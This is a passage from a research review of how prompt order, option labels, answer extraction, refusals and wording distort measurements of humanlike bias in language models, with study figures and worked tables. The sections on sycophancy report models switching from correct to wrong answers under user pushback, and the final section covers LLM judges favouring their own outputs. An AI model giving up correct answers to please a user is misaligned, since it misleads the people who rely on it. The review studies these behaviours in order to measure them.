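The first row implies that GPT-4 chose B about 78% of the time when B came first and about 71% when it came second. A researcher who used only the usual alphabetical order would have seen GPT-4 choose the first option about 78% of the time and could have attributed this to its position, although most of the effect came from the letter. Replacing the letters with symbols weakened the label bias but strengthened the position bias.

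The most biased version used letters in alphabetical order and asked which set was closer, which is probably how most people would write the question. In that version, GPT-4 chose B 92% of the time. Asking for an explanation reduced both biases but did not remove them, and telling the model that the order and labels were random did not help. Averaging over all the versions helped, because each set then had each position and label equally often, so neither bias could favour one set.

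No fixed correction would work for every model, because models favour different letters. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues that used 1,000 four-option questions from a balanced sample. LLaMA-30B chose A most often (34.6%) and D least often (15.8%), while GPT-3.5-Turbo chose C most often (32.3%).

Such preferences can also distort test scores. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, found that Claude 3 Haiku answered 67% of a set of exam questions correctly. When they moved the correct answers to the positions the model favoured least, its accuracy fell to 53%.

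Counterbalancing can cost the same as repeating a prompt. Didenko and colleagues cite a comparison in which GPT-4's agreement with human ratings was 60.9% when researchers spent their whole budget on repetition and 62.5% when they spent part of the same budget on changing the order. For ChatGPT, the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%.

### Survey answers that depended on the order

Some researchers compare models' survey answers with those of different groups of people to see whose views the models represent. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested this method on 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They used 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, a large census survey on subjects such as education, health insurance and income. For each question, they recorded the probability that each model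 gave to each answer letter.

With the options in the survey's original order, the models seemed to differ a great deal. Larger models spread their probability more evenly over the options, and to a similar degree on every question, although people's answers are nearly even on some questions and very lopsided on others. This suggested that the models were reacting to something other than the content.

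Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then put the options in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders for the longest questions and the OpenAI models. They defined A-bias as the share of answers that were "A" minus 1/k, where k is the number of options. On a two-option question, a model that answers "A" 80% of the time has an A-bias of 30 percentage points, and one that always answers "A" has the maximum of 50. All the models had a substantial A-bias, with the strongest in the small ones.

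Averaging over the orders almost eliminated the differences between the base models, which have only learned to predict text. Their answers were spread nearly evenly on every question. Models further trained to follow instructions varied more from question to question but still did not resemble the population. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census answers than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

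This gives a simpler explanation for some earlier findings about whose opinions models share. Suppose one group splits 55–45 on a question and another splits 90–10. A model that splits 50–50 is closer to the first group, whatever views its training text contained. An earlier study of opinion polls found that base models best matched people who were moderate, had lower incomes, or were Protestant or Roman Catholic. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that these groups' answers were the closest to an even spread.

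The even spread does not show that the models hold balanced views. A model that always answers "A" also picks every option equally often once each option has been "A" the same number of times, and the smallest models came close to doing this. The averaging shows that the apparent differences between models came mostly from order and labels, but it cannot show what opinions, if any, lay behind the answers.

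### Typing errors as a neutral control

People's survey answers also depend on how a question is asked. In written surveys, for example, people tend to favour options near the top of the list. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether nine models (seven based on Llama 2 and two versions of GPT-3.5) show five such effects. They changed opinion-poll questions in ways known to shift people's answers, such as reversing the options, removing the middle option, or turning a neutral question into "Wouldn't you agree that...?"

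The researchers also made changes that do not shift people's answers: replacing a few letters, swapping two letters in a word, or scrambling the middle of each word. These typing errors serve as a control. If a model's answers change after a few misspellings as well as after a leading question, its response to the leading question is weak evidence of a humanlike bias, because the model may react to almost any change in the text.

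No model showed all five human effects, and every model shifted significantly after some of the typing errors. Llama 2 70B, the most humanlike model, shifted significantly on the questions for three of the five effects. Random disturbance cannot easily explain these shifts, because the test averaged the changes over many questions, and changes in opposite directions cancel. The typing errors must have pushed the answers in a consistent direction.

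Training on human ratings made the Llama 2 models less sensitive to the changes that affect people, but more sensitive to the typing errors. In 23 of the 29 comparisons in which both versions of a model shifted significantly after typing errors, the version with this training shifted more. All these models are from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The control would work just as well on current models.

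### Order effects in current models

Order also matters in other parts of a prompt. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite studies from 2021 and 2022 in which a model's answer depended on the order of the solved examples placed before the question. Models from late 2026 still show order effects, but now mainly when the options are about equally good.

The matching pennies game in Foster's November 2026 study shows this. Two players each choose one of two actions without seeing the other's choice. In one version, the first player earns $200 if the choices match and $100 if they differ, and the second player's payoffs are reversed. The first player's two actions, Top and Bottom, therefore differ only in the letters that label them and their positions in the prompt. In another version, matching on Top pays the first player $800 instead of $200. In equilibrium, the first player chooses Top half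 the time in both versions, because the second player could exploit any other frequency.

Foster gave each action each letter and each place equally often. These are the shares of replies choosing Top when the models reasoned before answering:

| Model | Equal prizes, Top first | Equal prizes, Top second | $800 prize, Top first | $800 prize, Top second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 0% | 92% | 93% |
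| GPT-6 Luna | 98% | 2% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 | 100% | 1% | 99% | 100% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 93% |

With equal prizes, all six models almost always chose whichever action came first. Across the three prize sizes Foster tested, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Top was listed first in half of the prompts, so Gemma 4 chose it exactly 50% of the time, the share recommended in game theory. A researcher who looked only at this average would conclude that Gemma 4 randomises perfectly, even though every choice was predictable from the order of the actions.

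With the $800 prize, the order made little difference because the models had a reason to prefer Top. The exception was Nemotron, which as the second player chose the first-listed action in 95.5% of its replies, even in versions where the two actions were not equivalent.

Reasoning before answering nearly removed the preference for particular letters in this game, but it did not reliably reduce the preference for the action listed first. Without reasoning, Nemotron chose Z about three times as often as W when those were the two letters, although it looked unbiased by position, choosing the first-listed action 49.9% of the time. With reasoning, the letters hardly mattered, but it chose the first-listed action 82% of the time. Reasoning lowered Gemma 4's share of first-listed choices from 78% to 66%.

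### How a strong position bias hides a weaker effect

A position bias can conceal a humanlike bias even in a perfectly counterbalanced experiment. Suppose the wording of a question doubles a model's odds of choosing the cautious option. A model that starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, moves to 2 to 1, or 67%, so the experimenter measures a framing effect of 17 percentage points.

Now suppose the wording has the same effect on the odds, but the model also picks the first option 95% of the time:

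| Position of the cautious option | Neutral wording | Wording that doubles the odds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 97.4% |
| Second | 5% | 9.5% |
| Average | 50% | 53.5% |

The measured effect is now only 3.5 points. When the cautious option comes first, its share is already near the maximum, so it can hardly rise. When it comes second, its odds are so low that doubling them still leaves them low. Counterbalancing prevents position bias from creating a false effect, but it cannot restore the part of the real effect that position bias suppresses.

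In the extreme case, called position lock, the model gives the same letter regardless of which option it labels. A locked model chooses the cautious option 50% of the time under any wording, so its measured framing effect is zero. If a model is locked on 60% of the questions and has a framing effect of 20 points on the others, the average effect is 8 points.

### The position-lock study

Won, Jang and Kim show in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) how position lock can make a model look neutral. In July 2026, they gave nine models 18 dilemmas, including workplace trade-offs, in which no rule settled the choice. The models had to answer with a single letter. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times, 20 times with a given option as A and 20 times with it as B.

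The researchers used a concentration index to measure how strongly a model commits to its choices. Each dilemma scores 2 × |P − 0.5|, where P is the share of answers that choose a given option, and the index is the average over the 18 dilemmas. Scores range from 0 for an even split to 1 when the model always chooses the same option. On one dilemma, Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options were swapped and chose the same option 93% of the time, for a score of 0.86. Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times. Because each option was labeled B half the time, it chose each one 20 times and scored 0, the same score it would have received if it had found the dilemma perfectly balanced.

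Won and colleagues counted a dilemma as locked if the most common letter was the same in both orders:

| Model | Concentration index | Locked dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.06 | 18 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.79 | 3 |
| Grok-3 | 0.79 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 1 |
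| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 |

The three models that seemed least committed also had the most locked dilemmas. Opus's index was 0.62 on the seven dilemmas where it was not locked, and Sonnet's was 0.87 on its nine. These higher figures cover only selected dilemmas, so they cannot replace the overall index, but they show that the low averages combine real choices with answers that did not depend on the content.

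Some apparent locks are due to chance. An indifferent model that answers at random will have the same majority letter in both orders about 34% of the time, so it will look locked on about 6 of the 18 dilemmas. DeepSeek's 18 and Opus's 11 are clearly more than that, but Sonnet's 9 could be chance (p ≈ 0.12), and Won and colleagues do not settle whether it is.

Chance also affects the index. An indifferent model that answered each dilemma 40 times at random would rarely split its answers exactly evenly, so it would score about 0.13 on average. DeepSeek scored lower, at 0.06, because it chose B in 95% of its answers, which split them between the options more evenly than random choices would.

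### Why the correlation is largely built in

Across the nine models, the correlation between the index and the share of locked dilemmas was −0.986. Won and colleagues explain that most of this correlation follows from the definitions. A fully locked dilemma has P = 0.5 and adds nothing to the index, so the index can hardly exceed the share of dilemmas that are not locked. For Opus, that limit is 7/18, or 0.39, and the measured index was 0.34.

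Suppose every model scored 0.85 on each unlocked dilemma and 0 on each locked one. Each model's index would then be 0.85 times its share of unlocked dilemmas, and the correlation would be exactly −1, regardless of the models' values or what caused the locks.

The limit is only approximate because a dilemma can count as locked even if the model doesn't always answer with the same letter. If a model answers A 20 times out of 20 in one order and 14 times out of 20 in the other, the dilemma counts as locked because A is the majority letter in both. But the model has chosen one option 26 times out of 40, so the dilemma scores 0.30 instead of 0.

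### Readings that changed with the setting

Stronger evidence comes from testing the same models again in other settings. The researchers had first reached the Claude models through a subscription command-line program and DeepSeek through a program that left it little room to reason. They then sent the same dilemmas directly to the companies' servers, with and without reasoning. The table gives the index, with the share of locked dilemmas in brackets:

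| Model | First test | Direct, reasoning off | Direct, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 (61%) | 0.66 (39%) | 0.64 (22%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 (50%) | 0.79 (28%) | 0.67 (17%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.06 (100%) | No reading | 0.63 (22%) |

All three models looked much more committed in the later tests. DeepSeek went from apparent neutrality to clear choices, but both the program and how much the model could reason had changed. The index for the Claude models rose before reasoning was switched on, so the change of program must explain that rise. Turning reasoning on further reduced the number of locked dilemmas but did not raise the index. Even at the maximum setting, Opus reasoned on only 127 of 720 prompts.

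The later readings also depend on the setting, so Won and colleagues do not treat them as the models' true values. They claim that a low index cannot be interpreted until the researcher has ruled out position lock. They recommend reporting the share of locked dilemmas next to every index and comparing it with the share expected by chance.

Position lock is unlikely to explain clear disagreements between models, because a locked model stays near 50%. For example, GPT-5.5 and Grok-3 fell on opposite sides of 50% on ten dilemmas, with each model more than 10 percentage points away from it.

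### Two factors in one bias score

A common way to measure option bias is to count how often a model chooses each letter over a whole test. If the correct answers are evenly distributed and A still gets far more than its share, the model seems to favour A. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, October 2026) proves that such a score combines two different behaviours.

One way to measure order bias is to ask each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appears once under each letter. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen option changes with the order. The positional skew measures how unevenly the model's answers to those questions are spread across the letters. The pooled score is the standard deviation of the letters' shares over all answers, and it equals the flip rate multiplied by the skew. Questions with a stable answer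 add no unevenness, because the chosen option appears once under each letter.

Two imaginary models with 100 four-option questions can therefore get the same score for different reasons:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Questions whose answer changes | 20 | 60 |
| Letters chosen on those questions (A, B, C, D) | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% |
| Positional skew | 0.260 | 0.087 |
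| Letters chosen on all questions | 34%, 22%, 22%, 22% | 34%, 22%, 22%, 22% |
| Pooled score | 0.052 | 0.052 |

Models X and Y have identical overall letter counts, but X rarely changes its answer and strongly favours A when it does, while Y changes its answer on most questions and favours A only mildly.

The pooled score can even be zero when no answer depends on the content. Suppose a model answers A in both orders on half of its two-option questions and B in both orders on the other half. Each letter and each option gets 50% of the answers, so the pooled score and the concentration index are both zero. The flip rate is 100%, because swapping the order changes the chosen option on every question.

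Ok and colleagues measured both factors in 41 open models on 12 multiple-choice tests. Models with higher accuracy changed their answers much less often (rank correlation of −0.95). Answers changed mostly on questions where the model gave its top two options similar probabilities, which fits Foster's finding that order mattered most when the options were equally good.

The two factors also explain why common corrections have different effects. One method estimates how much a model favours each letter and divides that preference out of its answers. It reduced the skew but left the flip rate almost unchanged. Another method asks each question with the options in one order and then in reverse, multiplies each option's two probabilities, and picks the option with the highest product. It cut the flip rate by about a third and reduced the skew somewhat.

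The second method raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, but the share of questions on which the models chose the same wrong option in every order also rose, by 6.2 points. Likewise, when a model gives the same answer in every order in a bias experiment, this shows only that the order did not determine the answer.

These flip rates come from settings where the same prompt should always give the same answer. When answers are sampled randomly, some will change between orders by chance, so researchers need a baseline like the one in the position-lock study.

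### Differences that counterbalancing does not cover

Counterbalancing removes only the influence of the features the researcher varies, usually the order and labels. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024), which was revised in 2026 to test newer models, examines whether a framing effect survives small changes in the rest of the prompt. The models chose between a five-hour flight for $200 and a two-hour flight for $350. In Muse Glimmer, changing "costs $200" to "costs only $200" raised the probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 43.8% to 53.1%. This shift is humanlike, since "only" is meant to make a price look small.

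Mohammadi then combined ten small edits, such as replacing a comma with a semicolon, to produce 1,024 versions of the question. Adding "only" raised the probability of choosing the cheaper flight in 347 versions, lowered it in 429, and left it unchanged in 248. In two Gemma models, the word lowered the probability in nearly every version. Adding four invisible characters after the original question, without the word "only", raised Muse Glimmer's probability from 43.8% to 53.1%.

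When Won and colleagues translated their dilemmas from Korean into English, the share of answers choosing a given option moved by about 20 percentage points on average in the eight models they retested. So even if a researcher balances the order and letters of the options perfectly, the result can still depend on the one wording or language used.

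## How reading the answer changes the result

Even when the options are balanced, a researcher has to work out which one the model chose. Answer extraction is the procedure that turns a model's output into a recorded answer. Two extraction procedures can produce different recorded answers from the same model, and sometimes from the same reply.

### One reply, several recorded answers

Suppose a researcher gives a model the disease question, with the certain programme as option A and the gamble as option B. The model replies, "A strong case exists for both programmes, but I would choose B."

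First-token scoring records the option label that the model gives the highest probability of being the first token of its reply. Suppose the reply would start with "I" 50% of the time, "A" 30% of the time and "B" 5% of the time. The researcher compares only the two labels and records A, with a probability of 30/(30 + 5), or 86%. But most of that 30% comes from sentences that begin with the word "A", which can be the same token as the label.

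Pattern matching extracts an answer by applying a fixed rule to the text. From the same response, a rule that takes the first standalone A or B can return the article "A", one that takes the last can return the choice B, and one that looks for a letter after "the answer is" can return nothing.

The researcher can also force a single-letter answer by blocking every token except A and B. The model then never writes its sentence, and at temperature 0 it answers A because A's probability of 30% is higher than B's 5%. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) points out that this kind of constraint changes the set of outputs the model can give.

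A structured form has named fields for the model to fill in. If the reasoning field comes before the answer field, the model can write its sentence first and then enter B. A person who reads the full reply would also record B, and so would a competent LLM judge, which is a language model used to grade or compare model outputs.

| Method | Recorded answer |
|---|---|
| First-token scoring | A |
| First separate letter in the text | A |
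| Last separate letter in the text | B |
| Letter after "the answer is" | None |
| Forced single letter | A |
| Form with reasoning, then answer | Probably B |
| Person or LLM judge | B |

Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight such methods. They described real survey participants from the United States and Germany to ten open models, asked how each person had answered political questions, and collected 32 million answers. Each question appeared with and without option labels, and with the options in the original and the reverse order. Ideally, a model would give the same answer all four times. The table shows the agreement for the largest models (32 to 70 billion parameters), where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce:

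| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| First-token scoring | 0.27 |
| First token after the prefix "My answer is" | 0.32 |
| First token, limited to valid options | 0.53 |
| Form with reasoning, then answer | 0.69 |
| Form with the answer only | 0.74 |
| Free text that the same model then classifies | 0.76 |

A method can produce perfect agreement and still be inaccurate, for example if the model predicts the same party for everybody. But the forms also matched the participants' real answers best overall. Letting the model reason first did not consistently improve the match.

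Researchers can often try several methods of reading the answer with little extra work. For example, *QSTN* (2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to models, supports token probabilities, restricted output and free text.

### When first tokens and written answers disagree

First-token scoring dates from a time when models were poor at following instructions. According to *Look at the Text* (2024), their written answers were often impossible to interpret, so researchers ranked the probabilities of the options instead. Chat models do follow instructions, but they may start with a word like "Sure" or refuse to answer.

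Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the answer indicated by the first token with the written answer in six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They asked 414 opinion questions, each with the options in ten different orders. The two answers disagreed 66% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13% of the time for the largest. Refusals caused much, but not all, of the disagreement.

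An example in the prompt could increase the disagreement between first-token scoring and the written answers. When the prompt illustrated the format with the line "Answer: C", first-token scoring recorded C for about 85% of the largest Llama 2 model's answers. The share was 32% when the prompt told the model to start with a single letter and gave no example. The written answers after the "Answer: C" example were spread much more evenly, so a study that relied on first tokens would have reported a strong label bias that the written answers did not show.

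Reading a model's written answer and reading its first token can give different results on many questions but nearly the same average score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, the two readings differed on 10% of questions for one Mistral model, yet its accuracy was 53.6% by written answer and 53.2% by first token. The differences almost cancelled because each reading was correct on some questions that the other got wrong. They might not cancel in a bias experiment, where the result depends on which answers change.

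*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi et al., 2025) measured how often a model's most probable first token was a valid option letter. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened on only 9.5% of MMLU questions. On the rest, first-token scoring compared the probabilities of letters that the model was unlikely to write first. Those small probabilities were still informative, since picking the most probable letter gave 63% accuracy.

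Gemma 2 9B did much worse under the same method, with 34% accuracy. When the researchers started its reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", accuracy rose to 72%. A study using only the first method would have badly underestimated this model's ability. On a test of moral choices, however, a prefix lowered the accuracy of another model, Gemma 7B, from 78% to 64%.

Researchers who use first-token scoring can check how much probability falls on the valid labels and whether sampled replies give the same answers, as Kang did in the audit of question-order effects.

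Reading the answer from the written text can also produce errors. Wang and colleagues compared several automatic methods with human labels. String matching identified the chosen option in 55% of replies, and a small language model given no examples did so in 35%. The same model reached 99% after training on 1,000 labelled replies. An LLM judge therefore needs an accuracy check before anyone relies on it.

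### A reversal in prompt sensitivity

Many studies have reported that small changes in a prompt's wording greatly change a model's test scores. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested whether this sensitivity comes from the models or from the scoring. They gave seven models six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. The templates differed in their instructions, their option labels (letters or numbers) and how they requested the answer. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four small open models, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

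Hua and colleagues first scored the open models on the multiple-choice benchmarks by the probabilities the models assigned to each option. They then gave an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, each question, its correct answer and the model's written reply, and asked whether the reply matched the answer.

The difference was largest on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With probability scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005, or half a percentage point.

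They also measured whether different templates ranked the models in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. These are the averages over all pairs of templates for the four open models:

| Benchmark | Option probabilities | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

With four models, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. Even so, a correlation of 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, means the ranking depended considerably on the template.

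For MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, the researchers also used a parser that simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same answer. The rank correlation across all seven models was 0.959 with the parser and 0.965 with the judge. Prompt sensitivity was therefore low with both methods, which can recognise a correct answer in different forms.

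The researchers also had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, a total of 600 answers per benchmark. These grades closely matched the judge's. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, agreement between templates on whether an answer was correct ranged from 0.67 to 0.79 on individual benchmarks and was 0.81 for all of them combined.

Some answers still changed with the template, even though the average was nearly constant. According to the human grades, Gemma 2 was right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions and 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions.

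Hua and colleagues measured accuracy, but research on bias also has to distinguish humanlike errors from other errors. Suppose a model answers 100 questions like the bat-and-ball problem under each of two templates and gets 80 right both times. If 15 of the 20 errors are humanlike under the first template and only 5 are under the second, accuracy is identical, but humanlike errors are three times as common under the first.

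Their judge also had an easier task than the judges in many bias experiments, because it had the correct answer. A question about preferences has no correct answer, so the judge has to infer the choice from the text, and its own biases can affect that inference. Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge gave almost the same results, so biases specific to one judge are unlikely to explain the reversal, though a bias shared by both still could.

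### Leaderboards and personality questionnaires

Rigid scoring can still change how newer models rank. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 open models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 settings that varied the option order, prompt format and scoring method. Gemma 4 31B's score ranged from 31% to 89%. It came first under 16 settings, Qwen3 14B under eight, and two other models under one each, with leads of one and three questions.

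The scoring method affected the results more than the order or the prompt format did. On average, the models answered 60% of the questions correctly under all six orders and 40% under all the prompt formats. Only 31% of answers were correct under both the standard written method and the two probability-based settings.

However, those two settings also changed the task. The model saw the question without the list of options, and the program measured how probable each option's text was as a continuation. The model could not compare the options before answering, so the difference cannot come from scoring alone.

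The written method had problems too. The program stopped each reply after eight tokens, converted it to capitals and searched for a standalone letter from A to D. It would read a reply beginning "This is a difficult question" as option A. It counted replies without a match as wrong. Parupudi recorded how many of these there were but did not separate them from wrong answers in the results. If a model chooses the right answer 90% of the time but the program cannot read half of its replies, the model scores about 45%.

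These results are compatible with those of Hua and colleagues because none of the 26 settings used a judge. The results show how much a defensible choice of settings can change a score, but not how much the models' intended answers changed.

The same problem affects studies that give models personality tests. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, asked 13 small open models to answer two questionnaires as five people. They used five equivalent versions of each of four prompt parts (the description of the person, the instructions, the questionnaire item and the option symbols), which gave 625 prompts for each person and item.

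For each item, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in answers came from the choice of person and how much came from the equivalent wordings and symbols. If the person explains 20% of the variation and the four prompt parts together explain 30%, the artifact share is 30/(20 + 30), or 60%. This share exceeded 50% for many items, and for some items even in the 14-billion-parameter models. Instructions and option symbols usually had the largest effects. Switching between two equivalent prompts moved answers by an average of half a step to one full step on a five-point scale.

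The artifact share depends on how much the five people differ, since differences between similar personalities would explain little of the variation in answers. Schwager and colleagues also read the answers from the probabilities of the option symbols. In the study by Ahnert and colleagues, results from this type of method agreed least across option lists. Schwager and colleagues leave open whether the artifacts would be as large in written answers.

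### Three ways of asking for a second answer

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give in to a user's opinion. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) measured it in 11 commercial models with about 760,000 tests. In each test, the model saw a question, an earlier answer (usually its own), and a line of pushback such as "I don't think your answer is right," and then answered again. A control version omitted only the pushback.

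One set of questions asked whether the narrator of a short story had acted wrongly. The researchers requested the second answer in three ways: a free reply ending in a fixed line with the verdict, a yes/no answer, or a choice between two labelled verdicts. They also varied the order of the verdicts in the request. For GPT-5 mini, the effect of that order changed direction with the format:

| Format | Largest order effect in GPT-5 mini |
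|---|---|
| Free reply | 15.8 points towards the verdict listed first |
| Yes/no | 23.3 points towards the answer listed last |
| Labelled choice | 12.9 points towards the verdict listed last |

A researcher who tested only one format could report that this model favours the first option or the last, depending on the format. Most other models showed small order effects or none. Huang and Zhang balanced the order within every format, so these effects largely cancel in their main results.

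The format also changed how sycophantic the models seemed. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replied freely, the pushback "I don't think your answer is right" made it change its verdict 21.7 percentage points more often than in the control. With yes/no answers, the increase was only 4.2 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the effect of a user who was certain of the opposite verdict was about 15 points larger with yes/no answers than with free replies.

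Yes/no questions have another problem, because pushback often makes models more likely to answer "no", whatever the question. Suppose a researcher asks half of the time whether an action was wrong and half of the time whether it was acceptable. Before the pushback, the model answers "yes" to 60% of the questions about "wrong" and 40% of the questions about "acceptable", so both versions put the share of "wrong" verdicts at 60%. Then pushback lowers both "yes" rates by 10 points:

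| | "Was it wrong?" | "Was it acceptable?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" verdicts before pushback | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| "Wrong" verdicts after pushback | 50% | 70% | 60% |

The average verdict has not changed, but a researcher who uses only one question would find a 10-point shift in one direction or the other. In this example, the sum of the two "yes" rates falls by 20 points. Huang and Zhang measured the largest fall, 26.4 points, in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Averaging the two questions removes the problem only if neither "yes" rate is already close to 0% or 100%.

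### What a flip rate mixes together

Many studies summarise sycophancy as a flip rate, the share of answers that a model changes after pushback. This number counts corrections and capitulations alike. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions with two options:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before pushback | 50 | 50 |
| Changed from wrong to correct | 30 | 5 |
| Changed from correct to wrong | 5 | 30 |
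| Flip rate | 35% | 35% |
| Correct after pushback | 75 | 25 |

Huang and Zhang found a similar contrast with arithmetic problems, where they knew the correct answers. Pushback from a user who was fairly confident of the opposite answer made Claude Sonnet 4.6 give up wrong answers more often than correct ones, by 51 points. It made Claude Haiku 4.5 give up correct answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points.

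The written replies suggest why. Without pushback, 15% of Sonnet's replies contained visible calculations. Under four of the six polite forms of pushback, the share rose to between 70% and 91%, and most replies with calculations ended with the correct answer. When Haiku showed no calculations after the fairly confident opinion, it switched its answer 98% of the time.

Huang and Zhang counted a reply as a recalculation if it contained at least three written intermediate values. Two LLM judges read 1,978 of the replies and agreed almost perfectly on whether a reply recalculated (0.96, where 1 is full agreement) and on its final answer (1.00). They agreed much less on whether the calculation was complete (0.34). Judges can therefore be unreliable about how a model reached its answer even when they reliably identify the answer.

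A flip rate also includes changes that would have happened without any pushback. If a model answers A in 80% of draws and the recorded first answer is B, a fresh draw would change the answer 80% of the time. Models usually keep their earlier answer more often than a fresh draw would, but on the hardest arithmetic problems Haiku still changed about a quarter of its answers without pushback. Subtracting the control's flip rate removes these changes from the estimate.

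The choice of questions also affects how sycophantic a model appears. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its moral verdicts 25.5 percentage points more often on average when a user was fairly confident of the opposite verdict. The effect was 17.5 points on questions where the model had given the same answer in all 21 earlier draws, and 91.7 points on ten questions where those draws were clearly divided. A test with more of these divided questions would make the same model look far more sycophantic.

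### Refusals and unreadable replies

Refusals and unreadable replies are missing data. They can create a bias score if they are more common for one answer than for another. Suppose a model's true preference is for the certain programme 60% of the time, whether the disease question describes lives saved or deaths. In the lives-saved version, it answers all 100 times and chooses the certain programme 60 times. In the deaths version, it refuses 30 times, always when it would otherwise have chosen the programme under which 400 people die for certain. That leaves 30 choices of the certain programme and 40 of the gamble. The apparent framing effect depends on how the researcher treats the refusals:

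| Treatment of the 30 refusals | Certain programme, deaths version | Apparent framing effect |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 30 of 70, or 43% | 17 points |
| Split them evenly | 45 of 100 | 15 points |
| Count them all as the gamble | 30 of 100 | 30 points |
| Count them all as the certain programme | 60 of 100 | 0 points |

Refusals can also hide a bias. Suppose a model would choose the certain programme in 60 of 100 trials when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and in 40 of 100 when they are described as deaths. The true effect is 20 points. If the model refuses to answer in 30 of the 60 deaths trials where it would have gambled, and those refusals are excluded, it chooses the certain programme in 40 of the remaining 70 trials, or 57%. The apparent effect is then only 3 points.

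Refusals can distort the result even when both versions have the same refusal rate. Suppose again that the model's true preference for the certain option is 60% in both versions, and that it refuses 30 times out of 100 in each. If the refusals replace gambles in the lives-saved version and certain choices in the deaths version, the recorded shares are 60 out of 70 and 30 out of 70, a false effect of 43 points.

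Forcing a model to answer hides the missing data but doesn't recover what the model would have written. The smallest Llama 2 model refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, but first-token scoring still recorded answers. Ahnert and colleagues also cite Röttger and colleagues, who found that telling a model to take a clear stance changed which option it chose.

A number that fits the scale but means something else is harder to notice than an unreadable reply. Suppose option 1 means 0%, option 2 means 10%, and so on up to option 11 for 100%. If a model writes "10" to mean 10%, the program records option 10, which stands for 90%. Kraishan found raw quantities in place of option numbers, and some of them could cause this error on such a scale.

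Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting refusals and unreadable replies separately for each version of a question and calculating the result under the most extreme assumptions about them. In the first example, the framing effect could be anywhere from 0 to 30 points, so the data do not establish that there is one. Huang and Zhang left invalid replies out of their main estimates, but ran this kind of check wherever the invalid rates with and without pushback differed by more than 2 points. Even when they assigned every invalid reply to the same side, their main effects for yes/no and labelled answers kept the same direction.

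## Self-preference and cognitive dissonance: two claims tested again

Critics have retested two claims about humanlike biases in LLMs. The first is that LLM judges show self-preference, which means that when they compare their own answers with those of other models, they vote for their own more often than those answers deserve. This resembles people's generous view of their own work. The second, reported by a different team, is that GPT-4o shows signs of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they act against their own views, which can lead them to change those views.

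### Why a vote for oneself proves little

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models favour their own news summaries, and that this preference correlates with the ability to recognise them. Some researchers took this as a sign that models have a kind of self-awareness. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) that early tests did not check whose answer was better. A model that always writes the better answer should always vote for itself, but counting votes alone would make it look as biased as possible.

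A judge may also vote for its own wrong answer because it cannot tell that the answer is wrong. If it could not solve the question, it may be just as likely to miss the mistake in another model's answer. Its votes would then be poor, but they would not depend on who wrote the answer.

### Questions with known answers

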